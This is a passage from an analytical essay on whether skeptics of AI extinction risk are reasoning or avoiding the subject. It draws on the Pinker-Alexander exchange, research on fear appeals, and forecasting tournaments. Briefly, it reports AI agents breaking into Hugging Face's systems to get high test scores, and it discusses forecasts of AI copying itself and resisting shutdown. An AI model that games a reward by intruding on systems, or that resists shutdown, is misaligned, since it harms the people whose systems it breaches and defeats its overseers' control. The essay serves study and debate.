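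Objections can also overlap, so a long list of them can be weaker than it looks. "AI will stop improving soon" and "there is no such thing as general intelligence for it to have" may express the same doubt. If a skeptic holds both, along with a third, unrelated objection, and gives each a 20 percent chance of being wrong, she will put the chance that all three are wrong at 0.8 percent if she treats them as independent. Counting the shared doubt only once gives 4 percent. If she later drops that doubt, both objections go with it, and her estimate should rise to 20 percent.

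### What to check

A person who moves from one objection to another is behaving as both a considered dismisser with several reasons and an avoider looking for a new one would behave. An observer who wants to tell them apart can ask three questions:

1. Does the person concede that the old objection has failed?
2. Was the new objection on record before the old one failed?
3. Has the person's confidence dropped by as much as the old objection contributed to it?

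A concession shows that the person has noticed their earlier objection failed, but people dislike conceding in front of an audience, so a failure to concede at a public event proves little. An earlier record of the new objection is harder to fake. If the teacher wrote to a friend two years ago that machines don't want anything, she didn't invent that objection to escape her nephew's argument. Having no record is less informative, because most people never write their reasons down and new evidence can give someone a good reason to raise a new objection.

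The question about confidence is the hardest, and someone can do well on the other two and still fail it. The teacher might readily admit that she was wrong about arithmetic, produce her old letter, and remain at 0.8 percent. That would suggest either that the arithmetic never mattered to her, whatever she said, or that she isn't letting the loss of that objection change her confidence.

### The challenge and the letters

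Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander's exchange in the autumn of 2026 is a useful case here because both men have written about AI for years. On 20 September, Alexander posted that Pinker should stop calling worried people "paranoid and preposterous" and defend his position in public. He offered to debate Pinker anywhere, at any time. In another post, he accused Pinker of making or spreading several personal attacks, including claims that people fear AI because they are male and that nobody should trust them because of their unconventional lives.

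Six days later, Pinker's *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) appeared in the online magazine Quillette. He compared the challenge to a duel and declined it. He argued that a formal debate with an audience vote reduces a complicated subject to two sides and rewards clever put-downs, and that the result depends partly on who is in the audience. He said he shared Alexander's respect for bets but thought they should be about verifiable predictions. He apologized for any unintended offense and said he had never criticized Alexander or called him names. He stood by his claim that most of the scenarios, beginning with the paperclip maximizer, are preposterous, and said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

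His objections to debates would apply to almost any subject, and he later argued his case in writing, so his refusal is hardly evidence that he was avoiding the arguments. He also seems to have been harsher on people worried about AI as a group than on Alexander himself. In the 2023 passage that Marginal Revolution reproduces, he wrote that their discussions had lost touch with evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and real AI, and that they shared a bad habit of thought with parts of the effective altruism movement.

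Alexander answered with an open letter of his own. He agreed that live debates are a poor way to find the truth and said he had wanted one because he considered Pinker's public writing on AI dishonorable. He then addressed the arguments in Pinker's letter in order, and brought up Pinker's old forecasts as he did so.

### Alexander's charge

According to Alexander, Pinker seems to have thought at each stage of the development of OpenAI's GPT models that AI was unlikely to become more intelligent than it already was. Alexander dates the first such prediction to 2019, around the time of GPT-2.

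His second example comes from a 2022 discussion that included the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got very simple problems wrong, such as how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and by his account, Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. Aaronson's recollection in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* fits this. He writes that Pinker, Marcus and two others were on the whole more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

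Alexander also writes that in 2023 Pinker said the models of the day couldn't work out that a person who was alive in the morning and in the evening was also alive in the afternoon. Pinker added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." Alexander points out that GPT-4 could easily add two and one, and that GPT-5 could solve harder problems.

Alexander made a forecast in 2022 that could easily have failed, and it came true. In Lakatos's terms, that is a success for Alexander's view that the models improve as they get bigger. If he reports Pinker's guess correctly, the guess was wrong.

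The sentence from 2023 supports the charge less well. Someone can doubt that a technology will improve exponentially and still expect it to get much better at a steady pace. Whether the models have improved exponentially depends on how one measures them. So the sentence doesn't fully support Alexander's summary that Pinker kept expecting progress to stop where it was.

If the charge is entirely correct, Pinker underestimated language models several times, which is a good reason to give less weight to his next forecast about them. But those errors don't show that he *wanted* the models to fail, because a mistaken theory of intelligence would have led him to the same forecasts.

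### What Pinker conceded and what he kept

IT之家 reported that Pinker had already conceded in his letter that he underestimated language models. He also admitted he hadn't expected AI companies to release their products so recklessly, and he found it ironic that many of the people driving the race came from the group that had warned about it. IT之家's report doesn't connect the concession about language models to any particular forecast, so it may cover less than Alexander would like. But it concerns the subject on which Alexander says Pinker was wrong, and people determined to protect a conclusion don't usually volunteer such concessions.

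The objections Pinker kept are much older than the exchange. He argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can grow without limit, and that being intelligent doesn't imply a wish to dominate. He made the second point in 2015, three years before the first GPT model, in a short essay for the website Edge called *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*. Both points are in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). New Savanna's *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022) records that he was arguing with Aaronson about what intelligence is in July 2022.

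He hasn't dropped them since. In November 2026 he published a second, much longer reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), in which he traces his skepticism back to the 2018 book. A few days later he was the guest on Shermer's podcast episode *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (2026), whose listed questions include whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power and what "superintelligence" means.

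Pinker's argument that a clever machine needn't want power dates from before there were any models for him to be wrong about, so he does as well as anyone could on the question of prior record. Someone who first read him in September 2026 might think he had retreated to that argument, because he once doubted that the models would get much better and they did.

### How much he should have moved

It is harder to tell whether his confidence has dropped by the right amount, because that requires figures from before and after. He is suspicious of such figures, and the podcast page also includes the question of where the precise-sounding odds of extinction come from. His word "preposterous" doesn't give a probability, and he applies it to most of the scenarios rather than all, which leaves room for him to take some of them more seriously than he used to.

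How far he should have moved depends on how much his doubts about capability had lowered his estimate of the risk. In the teacher's case, losing one objection multiplied the probability by five. But a hypothetical skeptic might think there is a 50 percent chance that AI will become highly capable, only a 2 percent chance that it would then have aims that conflict with human survival, and a 50 percent chance that people would fail to stop it if it did. His estimate of the risk is 0.5 percent. When he becomes certain that AI will be highly capable, his estimate should rise to 1 percent, a change too small for readers to notice in his writing.

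Some skeptics have little reason to change their position as models improve. The computer scientist and entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan has suggested that AI may already have reached something like general intelligence. Yet in Mounk's interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, he puts extinction by AI in the same class as aliens landing tomorrow. Kaplan never relied on models being weak, so better models don't undermine his objection, though he could still be badly wrong about the danger.

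If Pinker's skepticism rests mostly on the point about domination, he is close to the invented skeptic, and a small shift would be enough. Alexander's best reply is that the failed forecasts are connected to the theory Pinker still holds. As he tells it, Pinker doubted in 2022 that bigger models would stop making such blunders *because* he thought intelligence was the wrong way to look at the problem. If the theory produced the forecast, the forecast's failure should reduce confidence in the theory somewhat.

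Alexander adds evidence against the theory itself. In humans, people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates. The same seems to hold for AI. He cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80 percent of the variation in models' scores on a given test. He also mentions a 2017 joke paper that "proved" machines can never be larger than humans because some things are tall and thin while others are short and fat, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

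Pinker can still defend his theory that intelligent systems are good at some problems and bad at others. His prediction that bigger models would still fail at the trophy problem also depended on the assumption that reading more text wouldn't teach a model to handle such problems. He can give up that assumption and keep the theory, as Le Verrier kept Newton's. The common factor among today's models doesn't refute the theory either, because the models could all improve together and still be unable to discover, without doing experiments, how to build a new weapon or run an economy.

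But by Lakatos's standard, he would then need to make a new prediction, such as a kind of task that even much larger models will keep failing at. Alexander accepts that current models are still worse than people at some things, but he expects further improvement to remove those weaknesses too. This is a substantive disagreement about the next few years, and both men could attach dates to their predictions.

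Pinker cites two of Alexander's estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, one in three from 2023 and one in five from June 2026. Alexander therefore became less worried while the models improved roughly as he had said they would. This isn't inconsistent, because he already expected the improvement and something else may have reassured him. But a skeptic can fairly ask what that was, just as Alexander can fairly ask why better models haven't alarmed Pinker more.

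The objection about domination most needs a test, because no change in the models' abilities bears on it directly. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't settle it. As Mounk describes it, the AI agents were looking for solutions to the problems in their test. Pinker's supporters can say that the agents were doing what the test rewarded and had no wish to rule anyone. His critics can reply that this is their point, since the agents broke out without any such wish. If Pinker wants a verifiable bet, he could offer one on whether AI systems that nobody has trained to protect themselves will resist being switched off in ordinary use by, say, 2030.

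## Ridicule, anger, fear and calm

Suppose a man at a dinner party hears that AI might kill everyone, feels alarmed, and makes a joke about killer robots. People laugh, his alarm fades and the conversation moves on, though he has found nothing wrong with the argument. Anger could also relieve his alarm, because complaining about the people who spread such stories would keep his mind off the danger to his children.

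In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte built a theory of how people respond to frightening messages around this idea. On her account, people first judge whether a threat is serious and could affect them, and if so, whether they can do anything about it. A smoker who thinks he can quit tries to reduce the danger, while one who thinks he can't tries to reduce his fear instead, perhaps by denying the danger or mocking the warning.

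If Witte is right, warnings about AI should provoke a lot of denial and mockery, because most people can do very little about AI. Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Jacob Coxon's warning left out what people were supposed to do. But someone who was never alarmed and simply finds the idea silly might make the same joke as someone relieving their alarm, and listeners couldn't tell the difference.

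### Dire messages about the climate

The best-known evidence that frightening messages can cause disbelief comes from climate research. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer proposed that dire warnings threaten people's belief that the world is just. Someone who thinks people generally get what they deserve will find it hard to accept that warming will ruin the lives of children who did nothing to cause it, and can resolve the conflict by doubting the warming.

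The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes a study in which researchers first asked 97 Berkeley undergraduates about their politics, their skepticism about global warming and how just they thought the world was. Each student then read a news article about warming. Half the articles ended with apocalyptic consequences and half with possible solutions, such as new technology. According to a Freakonomics summary that Blackman (2011) reproduces, the dire article made students with strong just-world beliefs more skeptical. The article with solutions made students less skeptical, however just they thought the world was.

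Psychologists discussing the study on the blog Psych Your Mind (2013) wondered whether people who believe in a just world tend to be conservative, in which case politics might explain the result. In Feinberg and Willer's second experiment, described in Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, 45 people online unscrambled sentences. Half got sentences that included "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the others got sentences that included "Often, justice will not prevail". Everyone then watched frightening videos about global warming, and the first group ended up more skeptical than the second. Because the sentences were assigned at random, politics is a less likely explanation.

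However, there were only about 22 people in each half, and other psychologists have often failed to reproduce the results of experiments that use scrambled sentences to influence attitudes. Both halves also watched the videos, so the second experiment can't show that the videos raised anyone's skepticism. Together the two experiments had 142 participants, which is too few to rely on without a larger repeat. In a much bigger project published in 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested eleven ways of communicating about climate change on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. Gloomy messages increased people's willingness to share climate information by 12 percent. This is some evidence against the idea that gloom generally drives people away from the subject, though the project didn't test the just-world idea.

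Frightening messages about AI don't seem to backfire on average either. In the Zurich experiments, catastrophe headlines made readers more afraid of catastrophe, and Field's short warnings changed little. But an average can hide a backlash among some readers. If 80 of 100 readers raise their estimate of the danger by five points and the other 20 lower theirs by five, the average still rises by three. To find those 20, researchers would have to measure fear and estimated danger separately for each reader, before and after the warning.

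### Health warnings

In 1987 Ziva Kunda had men and women read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a disease. Women who drank a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who drank little. Among men, who had nothing to fear from the claim, heavy and light caffeine drinkers were about equally convinced. The difference among women appeared only when the article presented the disease as serious.

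A woman who has drunk coffee for years and feels well has some evidence against such an article. But she has the same evidence whether the disease is serious or mild, so her experience alone doesn't explain Kunda's result. The wish not to be in serious danger explains it better.

Still, frightening people doesn't usually seem to make them defensive. In a 2015 review, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 248 samples, with over 27,000 people, to study "fear appeals", messages that try to persuade people by frightening them, mostly about health. The messages moved attitudes, intentions and behavior in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations on average, which puts a typical person who got the frightening message ahead of about 61 percent of those who didn't. The researchers found no circumstances in which the messages backfired.

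Other reviews give Witte's theory more support. In 2000, Witte and Mike Allen concluded that strong fear appeals produced the most change when people also learned of something effective they could do, and the most defensive responses when they didn't. In 2013, Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues used stricter criteria, accepting only experiments that varied both the threat and the remedy and then measured what people did. Just six qualified, and in those, a greater threat changed behavior only when people had an effective remedy.

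So at most, fear makes people reject a message when they have a lot to lose and no way to protect themselves. Ordinary people who hear about extinction fit that description fairly well. But the reviews mostly measured whether people followed the message's advice, and a smoker can mock a leaflet and still quit because of it. The reviews therefore don't show how often mockery comes from fear.

### Laughter among AI company staff

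After Coxon's warning in September 2026, the BBC spoke to several people who had worked at companies including OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind and who doubted that AI would cause mass death. Some reacted with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa", according to *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të*, Mesazhi's Albanian account of the BBC's report.

They also gave reasons, arguing that claims about extinction often rest on very hypothetical scenarios and no concrete evidence. A former OpenAI employee who knew Coxon from work thought his fear was exaggerated because he offered so little detail. For example, Coxon had mentioned AI agents making and using biological weapons without explaining how they would do it. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, argued that there is no real evidence that models will inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths. As Mesazhi reports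 it, his objection is to inevitability, so it doesn't address the view of someone who puts the chance at 10 percent, but it is still a reason that someone could answer.

Rishub Jain, who worked at DeepMind for seven years, thought people were laughing partly because the warnings were old. He said staff at AI companies hadn't woken up the week before with the thought that AI was going to kill everyone. Jain isn't avoiding the subject himself, since he founded an AI safety research company in 2026. His explanation accounts for the lack of shock, but people can be used to an idea and still believe it. *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, a New York Times report carried by The Straits Times in the same weeks, quotes an Anthropic employee's response to Coxon's warning, "It's what we've all been saying."

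Hugging Face joked too, even though it knew that OpenAI's agents had broken into its systems. Its website briefly carried a document telling AI agents that they didn't need to hack the company and should get their high scores somewhere else. People often joke about things they take seriously, so a joke about AI catastrophe is weak evidence that the person making it dismisses the danger, and weaker evidence still that they do so out of fear.

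### Contempt, anger and embarrassment

Contempt for an idea can come simply from judging it foolish. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* compares discussing extinction odds to a late-night dorm-room session, and imagines AI researchers introducing themselves by their percentages. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, its writer thinks such figures have no basis, and he adds that most of the insiders know very little about the fields in which they expect the catastrophe to begin. But he also criticizes left-leaning critics who reflexively said they didn't buy Coxon's warning, though an observer who noticed only his tone would probably have counted him among them.

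Hearing the same claim again can irritate people. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* begins wearily with the news that "another" AI researcher has quit. The writer argues that language models can't decide to wipe out humanity because they have no minds, and he blames the Hugging Face breach largely on poor security. His first argument is questionable, since the agents did real damage whether or not they had minds. But he gives Coxon the benefit of the doubt and says that having extreme worries "is not a sign of being wrong".

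He is also angry about wasted resources, lost jobs and wealth piling up among people who are already rich, and he complains that nobody really cares about any of it. Emily Bender makes a similar complaint in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), naming environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

If a person is angry because those harms are neglected, the anger should fade when someone takes them seriously first. For example, a speaker might spend half an hour on the workers who label data for AI companies, propose a law to protect them, and then turn to extinction. A critic who was angry about the neglect might now disagree calmly, while one who was angry because extinction frightened her would probably be no calmer.

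Some people laugh at AI risk arguments because they would be embarrassed not to. Patrece Lucas, a mental health counselor in Detroit, sent her friends a clip of Coxon's television interview to support her view that people trust AI too much. A few agreed, but others think she is "the weird friend", she said in Hindustan Times' *America’s great AI freakout has begun*. Someone who saw that might joke the next time AI came up, whatever he privately thought. An observer would learn more by asking him alone. The writer Jasmine Sun has interviewed AI researchers at length off the record. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of a conversation with her, researchers acknowledge the risks but build the technology anyway.

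### Moral opposition to AI

People who aren't afraid of extinction can also hold opinions about AI that hardly any evidence will change. The psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues examined this in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*. They use "moralization" to mean coming to treat a preference or practical question as a matter of right and wrong. They found that American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 contained moral language about AI at levels comparable to those for vaccines and genetically modified crops, with surges after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E.

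They then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Few people opposed AI outright, but most of those who did said they would still oppose it if it proved beneficial. In a later study, some of the same people did a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. People used AI 42 percent less for each standard deviation higher they scored on moralization. Some may have avoided AI because they thought it graded badly, but giving up a benefit suggests that they meant what they had said in the survey.

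An illustrator might think AI companies stole artists' work to build their image generators. Showing her how useful the generators are won't change her mind, and it would be odd if it did, since people don't usually excuse a theft because the thief made good use of the money. When an employee of one of these companies warns about extinction, she gets angry and calls it marketing. An observer would see strong feeling and a fixed opinion, but the warning may never have frightened her.

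The illustrator's moral opinion doesn't bear on how likely extinction is, though. The surveys asked whether people would accept uses of AI, and a person can refuse to change their mind about that and still be open to evidence about danger. If new evidence of danger doesn't change her estimate of the risk either, something other than her moral opinion must explain it, perhaps her distrust of everything the companies say.

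Distrust might also explain why the researchers found that a person's attitudes to quite different uses of AI tended to go together. Someone who thinks AI companies are dishonest would have a reason to oppose many of their products. An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* instead took the pattern as support for the idea that moral intuitions come first and reasons later. In a later essay, Oldemburgo de Mello grants that moral opposition to AI could be reasonable, then asks whether it is.

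### Why calm is no better guide

Even if ridicule and anger are poor evidence of avoidance, a skeptic's calm doesn't show that they have reasoned through the arguments. People avoid the arguments to stop feeling bad, so those who are best at avoiding them are calm, like the father who closed the tab on an article about AI.

Suppose avoidance keeps 70 of every 100 avoiders calm when AI risk comes up, and the other 30 get upset. Of every 100 people who dismissed the arguments after considering them, 90 stay calm and 10 get upset, mostly because they are tired of the subject. If 30 percent of the two groups combined are avoiders, an upset person has a 56 percent chance of being one. A calm person has a 25 percent chance, only slightly below the base rate. If avoidance kept 90 of every 100 avoiders calm, both groups would react the same way, and an observer could not use either reaction to tell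 them apart.

Anger and calm can both be signs of denial only if some other reaction, such as worried interest, counts as evidence against it. This condition applies to observers who treat anger as a sign of denial and calm as a sign of deeper denial, as some do.

Calm isn't a reliable sign that a person thinks the danger is small. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how AI researchers use a 10 percent chance of catastrophe as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. People outside the field hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety say the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of disaster. A researcher who has used such numbers for years may state one without showing distress. The investor Roy Bahat told the New York Times that by September even the sober researchers who had prided themselves on being evenhanded were "now sounding terrified".

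Visible fear is probably more informative than calm, since people are seldom frightened by something they consider impossible. But plenty of people fear house spiders they know to be harmless, and a skeptic could lose sleep after reading about extinction and still have a sound objection to the argument.

### When the feeling follows the threat

Kunda's caffeine study suggests a better test than how strongly people feel. She gave everyone the same claim and compared the responses of people it threatened and people it didn't. This is harder to do with extinction, which threatens everybody, but researchers could write versions of the argument in which different people are in danger.

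Suppose someone presents the case for AI risk to the man at the dinner party as a story about a distant planet whose inhabitants are about to build machines far more capable than themselves. He thinks it over and says they are probably in trouble. When he learns that the same argument applies to Earth, he jeers. The quality of the argument can't explain the change, because the steps are the same. He could still have a good reason, such as thinking that human engineers would be more careful, but then he should be able to say how the two planets differ. If he jeered at both versions, he probably just thinks the argument is bad.

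Another test is to add a remedy, as Feinberg and Willer did. A fire extinguisher on the wall doesn't make it any more likely that a fire will start. Likewise, a plan for preventing an AI catastrophe shouldn't make anyone think that catastrophe is *more* likely if nobody acts. Suppose the man puts that chance at 1 percent after hearing a warning, but at 10 percent after hearing the same warning along with a believable plan. The most natural explanation is that the plan made the danger easier to face. (It has to be a plan he likes, because people also reject problems when they dislike the proposed solution.)

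He may instead have trusted the speaker more for having a plan, since people with plans seem sensible. Researchers could test this by having a speaker give a second group the same warning, along with an equally good plan for an unrelated problem, such as traffic. If the traffic plan raises people's estimates as much as the AI plan does, they were responding to the speaker. If only the AI plan raises them, fear of the conclusion becomes the better explanation.

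## Failing to change one's mind

Nora and Victor hear the same news about AI and agree that it was three times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Nora had put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent, so she should now put it at about 43 percent. Victor had put it at 0.12 percent, so he should now put it at about 0.36 percent. They would then have responded equally to the evidence, but a listener might think that Victor had ignored it, because he'll probably go on saying that a catastrophe won't happen, while Nora will probably sleep badly.

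This is easier to see in odds. Nora's odds went from 1 to 4 up to 3 to 4, and Victor's went from about 1 to 832 up to 3 to 832. Statisticians often use the logarithm of the odds, because the same evidence then adds the same amount wherever a person starts:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}}=\log\frac{p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}+\log(\text{likelihood ratio})$$

The table shows what would happen if more news of the same strength arrived, each item independent of the others.

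| Items of news | Nora | Victor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.12% |
| 1 | 43% | 0.36% |
| 2 | 69% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 87% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 95% | 9% |
| 5 | 98% | 23% |

After three items, Victor's odds are 27 times what they were, but he may sound the same, like the retired teacher. To detect the change, an observer has to ask him for a number, or at least whether he is more worried now.

### Arguments that are no longer news

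An argument should move a person only once. If Victor read about instrumental convergence in 2023 and understood it, his 0.12 percent already takes it into account. A friend who explains it to him again, with more feeling, gives him no new evidence, and may take his lack of response for stubbornness. (It would be different if he had misunderstood it, or if he learned that someone whose judgment he trusts had come to accept it.)

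Events can also be weaker evidence than people expect. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* uses the example of Western weapons for Ukraine. On one theory, each new type of weapon brings a 2 percent chance that Putin uses a nuclear weapon, and on the other the chance is zero. Someone who starts with even odds and sees three new types delivered without a nuclear strike should still give the first theory a 48.5 percent probability. Likewise, another year without an AI disaster is weak evidence against the danger if the people who predicted a disaster didn't expect it that year.

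### Expecting to be more worried later

When a better AI system such as GPT-4 comes out, many people who weren't worried about AI risk become much more worried. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) describes this pattern and asks how worried people will feel once they can see advanced machine intelligence up close. He advises them to worry accordingly now.

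The advice follows from a rule of probability that people call conservation of expected evidence. If *H* is the claim that a catastrophe is coming and *E* is some possible piece of evidence, then:

$$P(H)=P(E)\,P(H\mid E)+P(\neg E)\,P(H\mid\neg E)$$

A person's probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities she might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. She can expect to change her mind, but if she expects her probability to rise or fall on average, she should have adjusted it already.

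Suppose Victor thinks there is a one in five chance that AI will be so capable in 2030 that he'll put the risk at 5 percent. That possibility alone contributes a fifth of 5 percent, or 1 percent, to his current estimate, so he can't consistently put the risk at 0.12 percent today. Someone who puts it at 0.12 percent can give himself at most a 12 percent chance of putting it at 1 percent or higher on any given later date.

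Carlsmith allows that becoming more worried can make sense for people who didn't expect AI to improve so fast, or who got other unexpected evidence, such as experts quitting their jobs. The pattern is a mistake only if people could have predicted it. Victor might also expect to *feel* frightened by a machine he can talk to but think the feeling would be an error, just as a nervous flyer expects to be frightened at takeoff but doesn't think the plane will crash. The rule applies to the probabilities he expects to give after thinking carefully, which may differ from what he feels.

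*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows how several well-known forecasters revised their dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. Its author writes that he sees these revisions as a hint of how he may soon revise his own dates, and therefore as a reason to do so now.

Many people don't change their minds about AI risk when new models surprise them, but the reason isn't necessarily avoidance. A person who pictures future AI as a slightly better chatbot will be surprised by each new model, and he may just be failing to imagine anything more capable. If he says after three surprises that he expects a fourth but sees no reason to change his estimate of the risk, avoidance becomes a more likely explanation.

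### Two months of paid argument

Nora's and Victor's starting figures are the final median estimates of two real groups who spent two months trying to work out why they disagreed.

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on particular dangers, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts. Participants could earn rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. The median AI expert ended with a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 0.38 percent. The two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so deferring to the better forecasters wouldn't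 have settled the disagreement either.

Some readers of the results, including Scott Alexander, suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction. So the Institute ran a smaller and more intensive project in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would bring them closer. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Josh Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the project in detail.

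The researchers recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, mainly researchers who worked on AI safety or knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, made the first recommendations. The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

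The median skeptic put in 80 hours over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant put in 31. The skeptics read a long series of essays on why this century might be the most important in history, and most of them questioned AI risk experts in three seminars. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and they had to summarize each other's views before looking for a crux. Moderators started discussions online and stepped in when people became combative.

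| Median chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group's median estimate moved 250 times as far as the skeptics' in percentage points. The changes were much closer in odds, where the skeptics' median rose by a factor of 1.2 and the concerned group's fell by a factor of 1.33. Both changes were small compared with the gap between the groups, and the median concerned participant's odds were still about 200 times the median skeptic's.

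The arguments may not have caused the changes in participants' estimates. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they had become more hopeful because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after GPT-4 came out. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them (a sixth skeptic's estimate also rose, but only because he had mistyped his first one).

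The participants seem to have understood each other. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other group had written about itself. One skeptic, apparently writing from the concerned group's point of view, complained about the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness" toward instrumental convergence. A summary can miss something that takes longer to grasp, and some participants did feel misunderstood. But these skeptics did engage with the argument, and they didn't confuse it with a film plot.

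### Which events would change their minds

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them events that might happen by 2030. The researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions and asked everyone how likely each event was and how likely they would consider a catastrophe if that event occurred. They wanted events that could be expected to teach people something. For example, a series of deadly and worsening accidents caused by AI would have raised the skeptics' estimates considerably, but they gave it only about a 1 in 400 chance, so waiting for it was unlikely to settle the disagreement.

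These are the median answers to four of the questions:

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics: chance of the event | Skeptics: chance of catastrophe if it happens | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: chance of catastrophe if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testers find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about AI risk | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
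| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 3% | 0.10% | 20% | 6% |
| AI solves new mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |

(Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend.)

The question about copying and avoiding shutdown did the most to narrow the disagreement between the groups. The skeptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments but would respond to a real demonstration, and the concerned would become a little less worried if years passed without one. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5 percent. No single question about the years to 2030 could account for more than about a tenth of the disagreement.

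One reason is that people who start at 0.1 percent mathematically can't expect to move far, whatever the question. The participants might also have interpreted the same event differently. Told to imagine that an AI had resisted shutdown, a concerned participant might picture it defying a powerful government, while a skeptic might picture a harmless program that only technically met the definition.

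Each group was most interested in whether experts of its own kind would change their minds. That could be conformity, but the researchers think it more likely that people expected their peers to change their minds only if surprising new information came out. The finding still suggests a practical test. If a skeptic says he would follow other superforecasters, then finds reasons to ignore them when they become worried, he is departing from his own rule.

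According to the table, the median skeptic said in 2023 that AI solving a new mathematical problem would leave his estimate almost unchanged. An observer who didn't know this could easily mistake a skeptic's lack of alarm at such a result for denial.

### Why the groups stayed apart

Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding or lack of effort was the main cause of the disagreement. They found more evidence that the skeptics and the concerned group expected different things in the long run. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 percent among the skeptics and 88 percent among the concerned. But when asked in what year AI would have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned gave a median answer of 2045 and the skeptics gave 2450.

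The groups' estimates were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population and widespread misery. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause at least one of these was 30 percent, and the concerned group's was 40 percent. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) emphasized this finding. Several skeptics also objected to their group's name, and one pointed out that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

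The groups also began with different ideas about how the world works. The skeptics thought that it usually changes slowly and that long chains of theoretical reasoning are a poor guide to the future. The concerned group trusted such reasoning more and started from the history of other species, many of which died out after a more intelligent one arrived. People can't easily test ideas this general in eight weeks, and they may not be able to say where they got them.

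None of this rules out motivated reasoning, which the researchers mention as a possible reason the groups continued to disagree. Someone who wanted to feel safe could find it easier to believe in a catastrophe in 2450 than in 2045. But a person who chiefly wanted to avoid thinking about the danger would be unlikely to spend 80 hours reading about it, or to estimate a 30 percent chance that AI would eventually do terrible harm.

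The sample makes the result hard to apply to other people. The skeptics had to have given estimates below 1 percent in a tournament that rewarded persuasion, which excluded anyone those arguments had easily won over. The project also included only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed strongly.

Still, participants in adversarial collaborations on other subjects don't often switch sides either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34 percent reported that their beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift, and 41 percent gave answers too complicated to count either way. Some said they had learned when their own theory held and when the other side's did. Careful people, then, often keep much the same opinion after a long argument, so failing to change one's mind in an argument is a weak sign of avoidance.

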